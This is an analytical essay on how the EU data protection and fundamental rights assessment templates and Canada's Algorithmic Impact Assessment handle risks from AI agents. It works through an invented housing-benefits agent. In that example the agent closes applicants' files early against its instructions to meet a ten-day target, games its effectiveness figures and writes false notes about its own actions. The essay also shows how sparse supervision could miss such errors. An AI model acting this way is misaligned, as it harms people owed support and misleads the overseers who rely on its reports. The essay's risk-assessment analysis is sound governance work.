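# What privacy impact assessment templates miss about agentic and emergent AI risks

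## The three assessment forms and the three AI risks

An organisation carries out an impact assessment before going ahead with a project, to study what the project may do to people or their surroundings. The International Association for Impact Assessment defines it as "the identification of future consequences of a current or proposed action". For an organisation that wants to use artificial intelligence, the assessment is usually a form with a set of questions and a signature at the end. Three such forms are the EU's data protection impact assessment (DPIA), Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Their drafters mostly had in mind databases and systems that score or sort people. Public offices and companies have since begun to use AI agents, which take actions as well as producing answers, and it is an open question how much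 of the risk from agents these forms capture.

### From environmental statements to AI forms

In *Privacy impact assessment*, Clarke (2009) traces privacy assessments to technology assessment, which an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995, and to the environmental impact statement, which the United States made compulsory for major projects in 1970. These statements soon drew some cynicism because, where the law required only a document, a damaging project could go ahead once the document was written. Reformers responded with a fuller process that included consultation and review, and privacy commissioners in Canada, New Zealand and Australia adopted that process in the mid-1990s. For Clarke, a proper privacy assessment looks ahead, weighs the interests of the people affected and involves senior managers. He contrasts it with a checklist completed by junior staff or lawyers,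 and he found that many official guidelines were already checklists.

A 1995 European directive required member states to have risky data processing examined before it began. About 17 of them wrote this into law, though unevenly. The UK introduced Europe's first privacy assessment method in 2007, and Ireland followed in 2010 (Wright, 2012). Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, then created a general duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

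Canada's form grew out of worry about automated decisions. A 2018 paper proposing it, *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, cited a poll in which only 30% of Canadians accepted the use of algorithms to decide who can get government support such as employment insurance. The AIA has been compulsory since April 2019, and its designers have since revised its questions and scoring several times, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The FRIA is the newest of the three. It developed from both privacy and human rights assessments, and the European Parliament added it to the AI Act during negotiations, as Mantelero explains in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

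### Who completes each form, and what a bad result brings

In the European Union, the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must complete a DPIA before starting any processing that is likely to bring a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It takes advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate asks the people concerned for their views. Article 35 does not require the controller to publish the DPIA. The data protection authority normally receives it unasked only when the assessment indicates a high risk that the controller has not mitigated. The controller must then consult the authority before processing starts. The authority has up to eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice, and it can also use its enforcement powers, which include a ban. A public office may not have to make its own DPIA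 if lawmakers assessed the processing when they passed the underlying law. Member states may also require prior permission for processing in the public interest, including for social protection.

In Canada the duty falls on the senior official responsible for the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments should complete the AIA when design begins and again before the system goes live, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and they must publish the final results. The answers add up to one of four impact levels. No level forbids a system, but higher levels bring heavier duties. Systems at Level II and above need expert review, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Under the directive's 2023 text, the head of the department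 must also approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

*Article 27* of the European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to complete a FRIA. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, while a provider develops a system or model and places it on the market. The requirement covers public bodies and private suppliers of public services that use high-risk AI, with an exception for critical infrastructure, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must complete the FRIA before first use and send the filled-in template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require them to wait or get approval if the result is bad.

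The duty to complete a FRIA does not begin until 2 December 2027, and the template is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, memory and permissions that let it plan and act towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text in response to text. Tools are other programs the model can call, such as a database search or an e-mail service. Memory holds a record of the task so far and sometimes notes from earlier tasks. Permissions determine which data the agent can access and which actions it can take.

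These parts work in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model its goal, a list of tools and the contents of memory. The model produces a next step, such as a request to open a file. The software checks the permission, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to produce another step, and the loop continues until the model's output indicates the task is complete or it reaches a limit. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats this use of a language model to break a task into parts as the distinctive feature of an agent. It adds that an agent can adjust its behaviour through memory without anyone retraining the model. Two agents with identical models may therefore behave differently after a month's work.

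Agents vary in how much they do alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates four levels of autonomy with the task of arranging a meeting. At the first level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, high autonomy, it schedules the meeting itself and notifies the user. At the fourth, it monitors people's availability for changes, reschedules within set limits and refers exceptions to a person.

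A system that only scores or classifies is simpler to assess than an agent. A fraud-scoring system, for example, takes in a record and returns a number, so an assessor who has asked about the data, the error rate and the people who act on the number has covered most of what can go wrong. With an agent, the assessor can list the tools but not the sequences in which the agent will use them, because the model chooses each step during the task. An agent also produces outputs beyond the one on the screen. The AEPD counts every call to an outside service as a partial output, which may carry personal data without the user or the controller noticing.

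### Misbehaviour, capability jumps and deception

Goal-directed misbehaviour occurs when an agent pursues its task, or another goal, by steps its operator did not want or had forbidden. For example, an agent told to get an inbox down to zero by noon might delete the unread mail. The Government of Canada warns of a similar risk, "misaligned task execution", in which a system optimises for the wrong objective or takes shortcuts.

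An illustrative case in the same guide shows how hard the diagnosis can be. A service agent is supposed only to draft replies, but during a surge in demand it starts triggering the closure of clients' tickets. Some replies in that ticketing system close a ticket automatically, so the closures could come from a configuration error rather than from the agent pursuing a goal. Clients get the same incomplete service either way, but the remedy differs. Changing a setting fixes a configuration error, whereas an agent that pursues a target for closed tickets may find another way to reach it.

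A capability jump is a large, rapid gain in what a system can do, through a new model, new tools or more computation per task. For example, suppose an AI office assistant can draft only one letter at a time when it is approved in spring. In June the supplier replaces the model, and the assistant can now work through an afternoon's backlog alone. This matters even if nothing goes wrong, because the person who approved the assistant approved a less capable system.

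A deceptive output is a misleading statement by a model about the world, its own actions or its reasons, made when the model has information to the contrary. For example, an agent might try to book a table, get an error message from the restaurant's website and tell its user that the booking is confirmed.

That last condition separates deception from ordinary error. Language models often produce fluent, baseless falsehoods, which engineers call hallucinations. If the restaurant's website had wrongly returned a confirmation, the agent would have sent its user the same message by mistake. Someone who reads only the final message therefore cannot tell deception from an honest mistake. Applying the definition requires a record of what information the model had, but no view on whether the model has intentions. Some cases are still awkward, such as when an error message has dropped out of the agent's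 working memory by the time it reports.

Emergent risk, which can arise within any of these three, comes from behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only after training, adaptation or interaction with other systems. For example, two online booksellers use pricing programs. One program always charges a quarter more than the rival and the other always charges slightly less, so together they push the price of a paperback into the thousands, even though each works exactly as its owner set it up. Goal-directed misbehaviour is sometimes emergent in this sense, and sometimes it results from a careless instruction that a colleague could have spotted.

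### The benefits agent

Suppose that a public benefits office pays housing support and uses an agent to prepare its cases. The office is invented, but the work resembles a use that the Government of Canada recommends, in which an agent reviews applications, checks them for completeness and passes borderline files to a person. The office rents its model from an outside provider. The agent's standing goal is to make every application ready for decision within ten working days, and it has five tools:

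- a reader for application forms and attached documents;
- a search across the office's case files;
- a query to the national income register;
- a mail tool for writing to applicants;
- an editor for the notes and the status of a case file, where the status can be open, waiting for applicant, ready for decision or closed.

The agent can read every case file in the office. It can write to applicants without a clerk's approval, and it can set a file to "closed", because the office copied its access rights from a clerk's account. A human officer, not the agent, grants, refuses or stops payments, with the agent's summary and recommendation on the screen. The agent keeps working notes on each case and a shared notebook that carries over from one case to the next. A log that the agent cannot alter records each tool use, and a supervisor checks one case in fifty.

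On an ordinary day an application arrives without a payslip. The agent notices the gap, queries the income register, writes to the applicant and sets the file to "waiting". When the payslip comes, it compares the figures, writes a summary, recommends approval and marks the file ready.

In the EU, this office would be both controller and deployer. The benefits agent does clerical checks and recommends a decision in the same run. In a Canadian federal department, the recommendation alone would bring it under the AIA. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists reviewing benefit applications and recommending approval or denial as within scope, and leaves out clerical work such as checking that an applicant has filled in the mandatory fields.

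### Four ways a form can miss a risk

The form has no field for this information. The assessor enters the ten-day target as a benefit to applicants, and nothing on the form prompts them to consider that the quickest way to meet it is to close the files of people who are slow to reply.

*The assessor cannot know the answer.* A form might have a question on whether the system reports its own actions truthfully. The office did not build the model and has never tested it for this. If anyone has evidence, it is probably the provider. An unknown answer can even improve the result, because the Government of Canada instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know.

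*The answer does not change the result.* The assessor correctly writes that the agent could close files by mistake, but the score, the approval and the safeguards are the same as they would have been without that answer.

An assessment answer can go out of date. Suppose an assessor notes in March that the agent handles only simple cases and passes the rest to a clerk. In June the provider replaces the model, and the agent starts completing the difficult cases too. Only a review trigger, an event or date that obliges the organisation to reopen a finished assessment, would make anyone revisit the March answer.

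These failures need different fixes. Adding a question helps where the form had none, but it does little for an office that lacks the evidence to answer. If staff have no test results, most of them will presumably answer "no" to a question about deception.

### A defect, or a job for another instrument

A form can also omit a risk because lawmakers made someone else responsible for it. A benefits office cannot test a frontier model, and there is a good case for leaving such tests to the company that built it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach. Providers must allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Canada has separate rules on security and privacy, and under its guide to agents, departments are to reassess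 the risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change.

This defence works only for risks that the other instrument covers. The EU uses "systemic risk" to mean harm on the scale of the whole market or society, and a few hundred wrongly closed housing claims fall far below that. The defence also depends on the provider's findings reaching the person in the benefits office who is filling in the form.

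Others would answer that the existing forms already cover these risks if people use them well. Article 35 requires the controller to assess risks to people's rights and freedoms without limiting which risks count, so a wrongly closed claim plainly qualifies. The AEPD advises controllers to start by treating the agent's work as if a human assistant or an outside agency were doing it, then examine what the agent adds. Its suggested measures, all within data protection law, include tight control over updates, hard limits on the number of steps and "calibration and alignment controls".

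That is good evidence that the law has room for agents, but weaker evidence about the forms, because the AEPD took 71 pages to spell this out and an assessor facing an empty box headed "risks" has no such guidance in front of them. Whether the forms are adequate depends largely on whether they only have to record what a competent assessor already knows, or also have to prompt someone who has never seen an agent go wrong. Longer forms may not solve the problem, if Clarke is right that checklists easily produce documents that show only a superficial grasp of it.

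## What the data protection impact assessment asks

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller carrying out a DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals, and list the measures it plans against those risks. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that the DPIA replaced a system in which organisations notified regulators in advance. A controller that skips a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR prescribes no format, however, so controllers have considerable freedom over what to put in a DPIA.

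The EU's national data protection authorities, which sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), agreed on a common form on 10 March 2026. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is the blank form, and the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) is a guide to completing it. Controllers may still assess risk by any method they prefer. The EDPB offers the form as a minimum record that every authority will readily accept.

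Both documents are consultation versions, and comments closed on 9 June 2026. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, national authorities will then adopt the form either as their only standard or as a "meta-template" that they align their own templates with. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Article 35 has not changed either. The GDPR amendments now under negotiation are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. A day later, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the Council was about to enter trilogue, the three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission. On 17 November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as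 planned.

### Describing the agent

The form opens with the controller, its processors, the launch date and the reasons for doing a DPIA. Nine of the tick-boxes repeat criteria from older guidelines by EU regulators. Under those guidelines, processing that meets two of the criteria usually needs a DPIA. The benefits office could easily tick five, because it evaluates people's economic situation, matches its files against the income register, deals with people who depend on it, uses new technology, and can keep someone from using a service.

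The next field is for the purposes, where the office would write something like "preparing housing support applications for decision". The agent works from a narrower instruction, to make every application ready within ten working days. Goal-directed misbehaviour starts where that instruction differs from the office's purpose, but the form has no field for the instruction.

In the functional description, the assessor divides the processing into phases and ticks whether each one involves collection, use, storage, sharing or deletion. The benefits agent's usual work fits this table well enough: intake, completeness check, register query, letter to the applicant, summary. But the table describes one sequence of steps, and the agent can take others. A careful assessor can mention this in the entry on use, because the EDPB wants that entry to cover the technologies and any automated decision-making.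 An assessor can also fill in every box without mentioning it, by copying the phases from the supplier's brochure.

The inventory of assets shows the agent more clearly. The EDPB counts any resource used to process personal data as an asset, and its examples include servers, staff, contracts, and "APIs and models". (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) The office would list the model, the five tools, the shared notebook, the log, and the clerk's access rights, which the agent holds. An entry such as "case-file editor, may set status to closed" would record the most dangerous permission where a colleague may question it.

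The explainer also advises the assessor to group assets and keep the detailed inventory elsewhere, and "easily substitutable" elements usually need no entry of their own. A rented model is hardly a minor element, but a provider can substitute it overnight. If the row reads "language model, hosted by provider", it remains true after a capability jump. The form does have a tick-box for reopening a DPIA because the processing or its context has changed, though somebody has to notice the change first. (The rules on review triggers come later, with the capability measurements.)

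After the description, the assessor lists the safeguards for each GDPR principle and each data subject right, and marks each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The EDPB reserves "implemented" for a safeguard that operates in the live system, with evidence that it works.

One row concerns the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The office would write that a human officer makes every decision, which is how it designed the process and is true of grants and refusals. But if the agent closes the file of someone who was slow to reply, the application ends without any officer seeing it, and the office's answer is wrong for that case.

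The row on accuracy partly covers deceptive outputs. Suppose the mail tool returns an error and the agent writes "letter sent, no reply" on an applicant's file. The note is false information about the applicant, so it's inaccurate personal data whatever the model had in its memory at the time. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, repeats this definition in its report on agentic AI (*Data protection and privacy risks*). An office can therefore record the harm without deciding whether a model can deceive.

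The cause is easier to miss. The usual measures for accuracy are better source data and a chance for people to correct mistakes, and neither would catch an agent that misreports its own actions. The benefits office could catch this by comparing the agent's notes with the tool log, which the agent cannot alter, but nothing in the accuracy row would prompt an assessor to suggest that comparison.

### Necessity

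The printed form has a field for whether the processing is effective and as unintrusive as possible, with evidence. In its explainer, the EDPB goes further and tells the assessor to analyse whether the processing "demonstrably works as intended". This may be the hardest requirement in either document for an agent to meet. An office that took it literally would need test results before launch. The EDPB also lists failure to pass any of the required tests as a ground for abandoning the processing.

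The assessor can also use this field to compare the agent with simpler tools. A small program that flags missing payslips would do part of the agent's work without reading every case file in the office. With its copied access rights, the benefits agent would be hard to justify as the least intrusive option, and a good data protection officer would probably object at this point. The objection would rest on conventional privacy grounds, but acting on it would also leave the agent fewer ways to misbehave.

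An agent's misbehaviour can inflate the evidence that it is effective. If the office reports that 96% of applications left the queue within ten days, that figure includes the files the agent closed too early. The office therefore needs a measure that the agent cannot improve by closing files too early, such as the number of eligible people who end up with support.

### Threats by design and threats by deviation

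The form has two tables for threats. Section 3.1, as the EDPB explains it, covers threats by design, which remain even when the processing goes to plan and nobody breaks a rule. Its examples of sources for these threats include long retention periods and unique identifiers. A benefits office that kept payslips for thirty years would expose people to harm even if its staff never made a mistake.

Section 4.1.1 (4.1.a on the blank form) is for threats by deviation, where something departs from the intended, compliant state or somebody acts maliciously. According to the explainer, typical sources are software bugs, misconfigurations, wrong access rights, operational errors such as sending data to the wrong recipient, poor maintenance, staff who exceed their authorised use, and outside attacks such as phishing.

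Suppose the benefits agent's instructions forbid it to close a file until the applicant has had thirty days to reply. On the ninth day, with a payslip still missing, the agent closes the file, which removes it from the count of late applications. The agent has pursued its assigned goal by forbidden means, and it is not obvious which table the assessor should have listed this risk in.

None of the listed sources describes this event well. The software ran each tool correctly, nobody attacked the system, and no employee abused their access. "Wrong access rights" comes closest, because the power to close files came with the clerk's account. An assessor might also stretch insider abuse to cover the agent by treating it as staff. Yet the EDPB's general description clearly covers the event, since the outcome departs from what the office intended. The EDPB also requires the assessor to consider,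 as a minimum, threats that could lead to "undesired modification" of data, and wrongly marking a case file "closed" is such a modification.

There is also a decent case for entering the closures in the other table. The explainer lists the purpose of the processing and "wrong design" among the sources of threats by design, and the office set a ten-day target and gave the agent a tool that could easily meet it. A sensible assessor would probably enter the closures in both tables.

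The choice affects the proportionality test, in which the assessor weighs the benefits of the processing against its effects on people's rights. For this test, the EDPB refers the assessor back to the results of section 3.1, the threats by design. If the office has entered the closures only as a deviation, it may weigh faster decisions against just the ordinary intrusions of an agent working as intended. The closures then appear only in the later risk table, where the office can offset them with safeguards.

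The entry also affects which remedy the assessor chooses. An assessor who writes "wrong access rights" will remove the agent's permission to close files. That is worth doing, but the agent could then meet its target by marking incomplete files "ready for decision". An assessor who had identified the target as the source of the risk would look for other shortcuts the agent could take.

### Likelihood times severity

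Threats from both tables go into a single risk table. For each one the assessor estimates how likely it is to materialise and how severe the harm would be, and usually multiplies the two:

risk = likelihood × severity

The EDPB lets the controller choose the scales for rating risk. Most have between two and five levels, with the results grouped as low, medium or high. The controller also decides what level of risk it will accept. Factors such as a large number of people affected or their dependence on the organisation can then raise a result, while factors such as existing safeguards can lower it.

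The benefits office might use four levels for each factor and treat a score of 8 or more as unacceptable. A wrongly closed claim can cost a family weeks of rent, so the assessor would rate its severity 3. The office could go ahead if the likelihood were 2, which gives a score of 6, but would have to add safeguards first if it were 3, which gives 9. The applicants' dependence on the office might raise the 6 slightly, but the result depends mostly on whether the assessor rates the likelihood 2 or 3, and the office has almost no evidence for choosing between them.

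A pilot provides only limited evidence about how often the system wrongly closes claims. If the office runs 200 cases and finds no wrongful closures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an office with 1,000 applications a month would wrongly close about 15 claims a month. This estimate assumes that live cases resemble the pilot cases and that the provider does not change the model.

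Supervision after launch may not establish the likelihood either. The benefits supervisor checks one case in fifty. Suppose the agent wrongly closes two files a month, or 24 in a year. If the checks are random, the chance that they miss all 24 is 0.98 to the power of 24, or about 62%. So the office could run the agent for a year, see nothing wrong, and lower its estimate on what looks like good evidence.

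The EDPB gives no instruction for rating an unknown likelihood. A controller may write its own rule into the method field, for example that an unknown likelihood counts as the highest level, but it may also enter "low" because nothing has happened yet. The Spanish authority (AEPD) is more cautious in its guide to agents. It argues that as processing grows more complex, controllers should eventually assume that failures will certainly occur, and should design the processing so that failures do little damage. Applied to the risk table, this principle would make the risk level depend on severity alone.

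A footnote on the form also allows a controller to treat a risk as unacceptable if its potential severity is very high, even when its likelihood is low. The EDPB attaches the footnote to the form's likelihood and severity columns, so an assessor can find it without opening the explainer.

The benefits agent could cause harm of this order. It can read every file and write to any applicant without approval, so it could send a violent husband who has an old joint claim a letter containing the new address of the wife who fled him. The office can decide that this risk is unacceptable without estimating how often it would happen. But the note uses the word "may" and leaves the office to judge severity. It also doesn't help with moderate harm to many people. A three-week delay for several hundred applicants is serious but not catastrophic, so the assessment again depends on a likelihood that the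 office doesn't know.

### The decision

On the last page of the form, the controller chooses whether to abandon the processing, consult the data protection authority, go ahead, or go ahead once it has met stated conditions. An official responsible for the processing must formally approve the DPIA, but explaining the decision is optional.

The benefits office may have less choice than a company about whether to consult the authority. The consultation box has a line for national laws that require prior permission. In a country with such a law for social protection, the office would have to go to the authority even if its risk scores were low.

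Conditional approval suits an agent best. The office could approve the launch on the condition that the agent loses the power to close files and a clerk approves every letter. The EDPB also expects a plan for monitoring and updating any safeguards the assessor added. But conditions are based on risks the assessor has already identified, so if nobody thought of the forbidden shortcut, the office will approve the agent without a condition against it.

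### Listing an agent's activities in advance

A more basic objection is that the assessor works out the risks in a DPIA from a description written before the processing starts, but an agent chooses its steps during the task. The description is therefore incomplete, and so are the list of risks and the office's weighing of benefits against harms, which both depend on it.

The objection has some force. An agent with five tools that takes ten steps can call them in 5 to the power of 10 sequences, nearly ten million, not counting variations in what it writes in a letter or types into a search. Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless, but no one can read through them all to find the harmful ones.

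Both regulators concede much of this. The AEPD observes that small variations, such as a delayed reply from another program, can make an agent respond to the same input with very different sequences of actions, which makes checks before launch "fragile". It also describes how errors compound when an agent makes a poor query, receives incomplete data, treats the data as complete and acts on the wrong conclusion. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a twenty-step task would come out right only about 82% of the time.

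The ICO expects that more capable agents may process information their developers did not anticipate, seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, or reuse data collected for another purpose. It also says this could tempt an organisation to define its purposes broadly enough to cover anything the agent might do. "Administering housing support", for example, would fill in the purpose field without ruling anything out.

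Defenders of the DPIA can answer that no assessment ever listed every act. The office could not have listed everything a human clerk would do in a year, and nobody thought the DPIA worthless for that. An assessor describes kinds of operation and sets limits on them. The EDPB's fields are open text, and its definition of a threat covers any circumstance or event that could adversely affect people's rights and freedoms.

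The AEPD also attributes unpredictability to builders' lack of control over information sources, service versions, memory and task planning, rather than to the nature of agents. On this view, a controller that cannot foresee what its agent will do has found a fault in its own system and should fix it before launch. The ICO reaches a similar conclusion, though it accepts that organisations do not fully control how an agent behaves. It says they still control whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to tolerate.

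Much of this answer holds for the benefits agent. The assessor doesn't need the ten million sequences, because the agent's permissions limit what it can do. At worst, it can send any applicant a letter containing anything from any file, give any file any status, write false notes, and flood the income register with queries. One person could write that list in an afternoon, and it would include the early closures and the disclosed address.

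The comparison with a clerk is less useful for estimating likelihood. Offices know from long experience roughly how often a clerk loses a file or skips a step before a deadline. They have little such experience with agents, and a new model can make it obsolete. The AEPD's advice on control also has drawbacks. The agency acknowledges that control is harder to maintain in more complex systems, and an office that fixes the order of every step gives up part of what it wanted an agent for. So the objection seems stronger as a claim about scoring threats than as a claim about listing them.

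### How far the regulators' readings reach

The February 2026 version of the AEPD's guide lists misalignment as a threat and defines it as an agent pursuing goals that diverge from those of the user or the organisation, or from its legal obligations. It distinguishes goal misalignment, where the agent pursues a purpose without regard to the real objectives of the processing, from behavioural misalignment, such as disclosing sensitive information to outsiders. The guide also lists emergent misalignment.

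The guide's next entry covers feedback loops, in which an agent stores its own output in long-term memory, later builds on it, and so repeats an early mistake. In the benefits office, the agent might write in its shared notebook that applicants from a certain hostel never answer letters, and then give the hostel's residents less and less time. The AEPD warns that in multi-agent systems such loops could spread a biased decision over thousands of runs before anyone detects it.

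The AEPD classes misalignment as a threat from *authorised* processing, separate from attacks and other unauthorised uses. This classification fits an agent that causes harm while staying within its permissions. But it does not match the EDPB's division between design and deviation, so a Spanish controller using both documents would have to translate one scheme into the other.

The AEPD recommends its own checklist, LIINE4DU, for threat analysis in general. One of the checklist's headings is "deception", but the guide to agents does not apply it to a model's false reports about its own work.

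The AEPD says that agents are a new technology, but that using one does not always require a DPIA. That depends on the processing and the type of agent, so an office might use the same agent for two jobs and need a DPIA for only one of them. If a controller adds an agent to processing that already has a DPIA, it should review that DPIA. Even without a DPIA, the controller must go through a new cycle of risk management, because an agent changes at least the nature of the processing.

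In the UK, the ICO says an organisation must carry out a DPIA if it assesses that deploying an agent will pose a high risk to people's information. It adds that organisations remain responsible for what happens to personal data and cannot blame the agent. It also says that agents' goals or decisions can "drift", and that organisations may need a separate system to check their logs.

These readings are generous, and they come from the bodies that would judge a controller's DPIA. In Spain, at least, an office that ignored misalignment could hardly claim that no regulator had mentioned it. But the AEPD calls its guide an introductory study and gives misalignment two short paragraphs. The EDPB adopted its form the following month, and neither the form nor the explainer mentions AI agents. The explainer's annex links to the AEPD's general handbook on risk but not to the guide on agents, so an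 assessor could follow every link for Spain without coming across the word "misalignment".

### Harms without personal data

Article 35 applies only to the processing of personal data, however broadly regulators interpret the DPIA's fields. The AEPD therefore leaves out agents that process no personal data. Its example is a group of agents that detects and explains anomalies in stock-market data. If such a system suppressed warnings to keep its number of open alerts down, investors could lose a lot of money, yet Article 35 would not have required a DPIA.

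This limit hardly affects the benefits agent now, because nearly everything it does concerns somebody's case file. It would matter more if the office also let the agent edit the public web page on housing support. To meet its ten-day target, the agent could then rewrite the page so that the rules sound stricter than they are. Fewer people would apply, and the queue would shrink. This would harm people who read the page and gave up. The office holds no data on them, and they may never learn that they were eligible.

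An assessor could mention this in the DPIA that the office already has to do for the case files, but the form's wording does not encourage it. The duty to carry out a DPIA arises from a high risk to "natural persons", which would include the discouraged readers. The columns in the EDPB's threat tables, however, are for effects on "data subjects", the people whose data the office processes. The GDPR itself uses the narrower term for this part of the assessment, so the EDPB can't solve the problem just by rewording the columns.

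Some harms fall outside the assessment even on a generous reading of its scope. The ICO excludes job losses, environmental effects, effects on competition and "collective disempowerment" from the scope of its report. The AEPD also excludes fraud, financial loss and the security of the organisation itself. It recommends that an organisation cover these alongside the risks to people's rights in its overall risk analysis, and coordinate the measures. That's reasonable, but Article 35 requires a controller to carry out only the part of that analysis that concerns personal data.

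## How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment scores an agent

To complete the AIA, Canadian officials answer questions about the system, the decision and the data, mostly by choosing from fixed options, many of which carry points. The total determines the impact level under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Officials do not have to estimate how likely an agent is to misbehave, so they avoid the problem the benefits office had with its DPIA, where the result depended on whether the assessor rated a likelihood 2 or 3. But a feature of an agent can raise the score only if there is a question about it.

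### Which agents need an AIA

The directive covers any automated system that a department uses to make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant housing support. It does not cover systems in test environments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes also exempting systems used solely for research and experimentation. A pilot that handles real claims would presumably still need an AIA, because its outputs affect clients.

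The benefits agent falls under the directive because it makes recommendations. If a separate program made them and the agent only checked forms, wrote letters and updated files, the office could argue that the agent's work was clerical and no longer required an AIA. The agent could still close files and send an address to the wrong person. Closing a file ends someone's claim, so it seems more accurate to treat it as a decision about a client, but the office would be the first to decide whether the directive applied and would have an interest in the answer.

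The directive would probably not cover an agent that rewrote the public web page on housing support so that fewer people applied, because the agent would have made no decision about anyone.

### Points and levels

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, according to the Government of Canada. The version in use in 2024 had 51, worth up to 126.

| Area | Questions now | Maximum points now | Maximum points in 2024 |
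|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 44 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 126 |

A project's level depends on its score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I (little to no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50% and Level III up to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV. If the tool rounds to whole percentages, Level II starts at 44 points, Level III at 86 and Level IV at 128.

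A system with the maximum score in both the system and algorithm areas would have 32 points, or 19%, and would still be at Level I on those points alone. In 2024 these areas could contribute only 6 of 126 points, less than 5%, so technical features now count for much more. But a project with no points in either area could still reach 137 points, or 81%, which is Level IV. The level therefore depends mostly on the data and what is at stake for clients. This makes sense because a crude program with a wrong rule can cut thousands of people off from their benefits.

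Another 41 questions cover mitigation, meaning consultations and safeguards, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, has 15% deducted from its raw risk score. A raw score of 90 (53%, Level III) would fall to 76.5 (45%, Level II) with 62 mitigation points but stay at 90 with 61.

Published results are consistent with the rule. One assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada has a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 38 and a final score of 46, which is 54 less 15%, rounded. At the time, the maximum mitigation score was 46 and the threshold for the deduction was 36.8. Another version of the same assessment had a mitigation score of 37, just above the threshold, and the same final score. The result would have been Level II with or without the deduction.

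On the current form, the deduction lowers any project with a raw score between 86 and 100 from Level III to Level II. Those scores make up more than a third of the Level III range. At Level III, a human must make the final decision. If closing a file counts as a decision, the benefits agent could close one alone at Level II but not at Level III.

A department can also miss 15 mitigation points and still get the whole deduction. The 37 questions on safeguards are worth 67 points, or 1.8 each on average, so the department could answer "no" to about eight of them. Those eight might include whether it monitors changes in performance, whether its audit trail identifies the version of the system behind each decision, and whether it logs when staff override the system. A department could qualify through its consultations and bias checks while lacking the safeguards that matter most with an agent.

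### The benefits agent, scored twice

In the tool's open-source code, each answer's name includes its weight. Choosing an answer named "item1-3" adds three points, as the Government of Canada explains to developers. Text boxes have no weighted options, so nothing an official writes in one can change the score.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of every question and option, but not the weights. The decision area has a single scored question, worth eight points, with eight categories of decision to tick, so each category is presumably worth one point. The benefits office would tick social assistance and perhaps economic interests, for one or two points. For the other areas, the averages have to serve as a rough guide, at 2.2 points for a project question and 2.6 for an impact question.

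This section compares two versions of the benefits agent. The first reads the application, searches the case files, queries the income register and shows the officer a recommendation. It does a little more than Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool*, which highlights key details in disability claims for staff to review. The second version, which is the one the office built, also writes to applicants and changes the status of their files.

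| Question | Only recommends | Writes letters and changes files |
|---|---|---|
| Is it at heightened risk of exploitation by malicious actors? | Arguably no | Yes |
| Is the automation full or partial? | Partial | Full, if closing a file is a decision |
| Will it have major impacts on staff numbers or roles? | No | Yes |
| How serious is it if the system wrongly overlooks someone? | Moderate | High |
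| Is the algorithm hard to interpret or explain? | Yes | Yes |
| Will the algorithm learn and evolve as it is used? | Probably no | Probably no |
| Does it do anything that no human does now? | No | No |
| Does it interface with other IT systems? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a process to control access to the system? | Yes | Yes |

Only the first four answers differ, and a reasonable official could dispute most of them. Fraudsters might submit false documents to a tool that only recommends, so the exploitation answer could be "yes" in both columns. An official who regards closing a file as clerical would tick partial automation in both. The extra points for the effect on staff are the hardest to dispute, because clerks would no longer write the letters or update the files.

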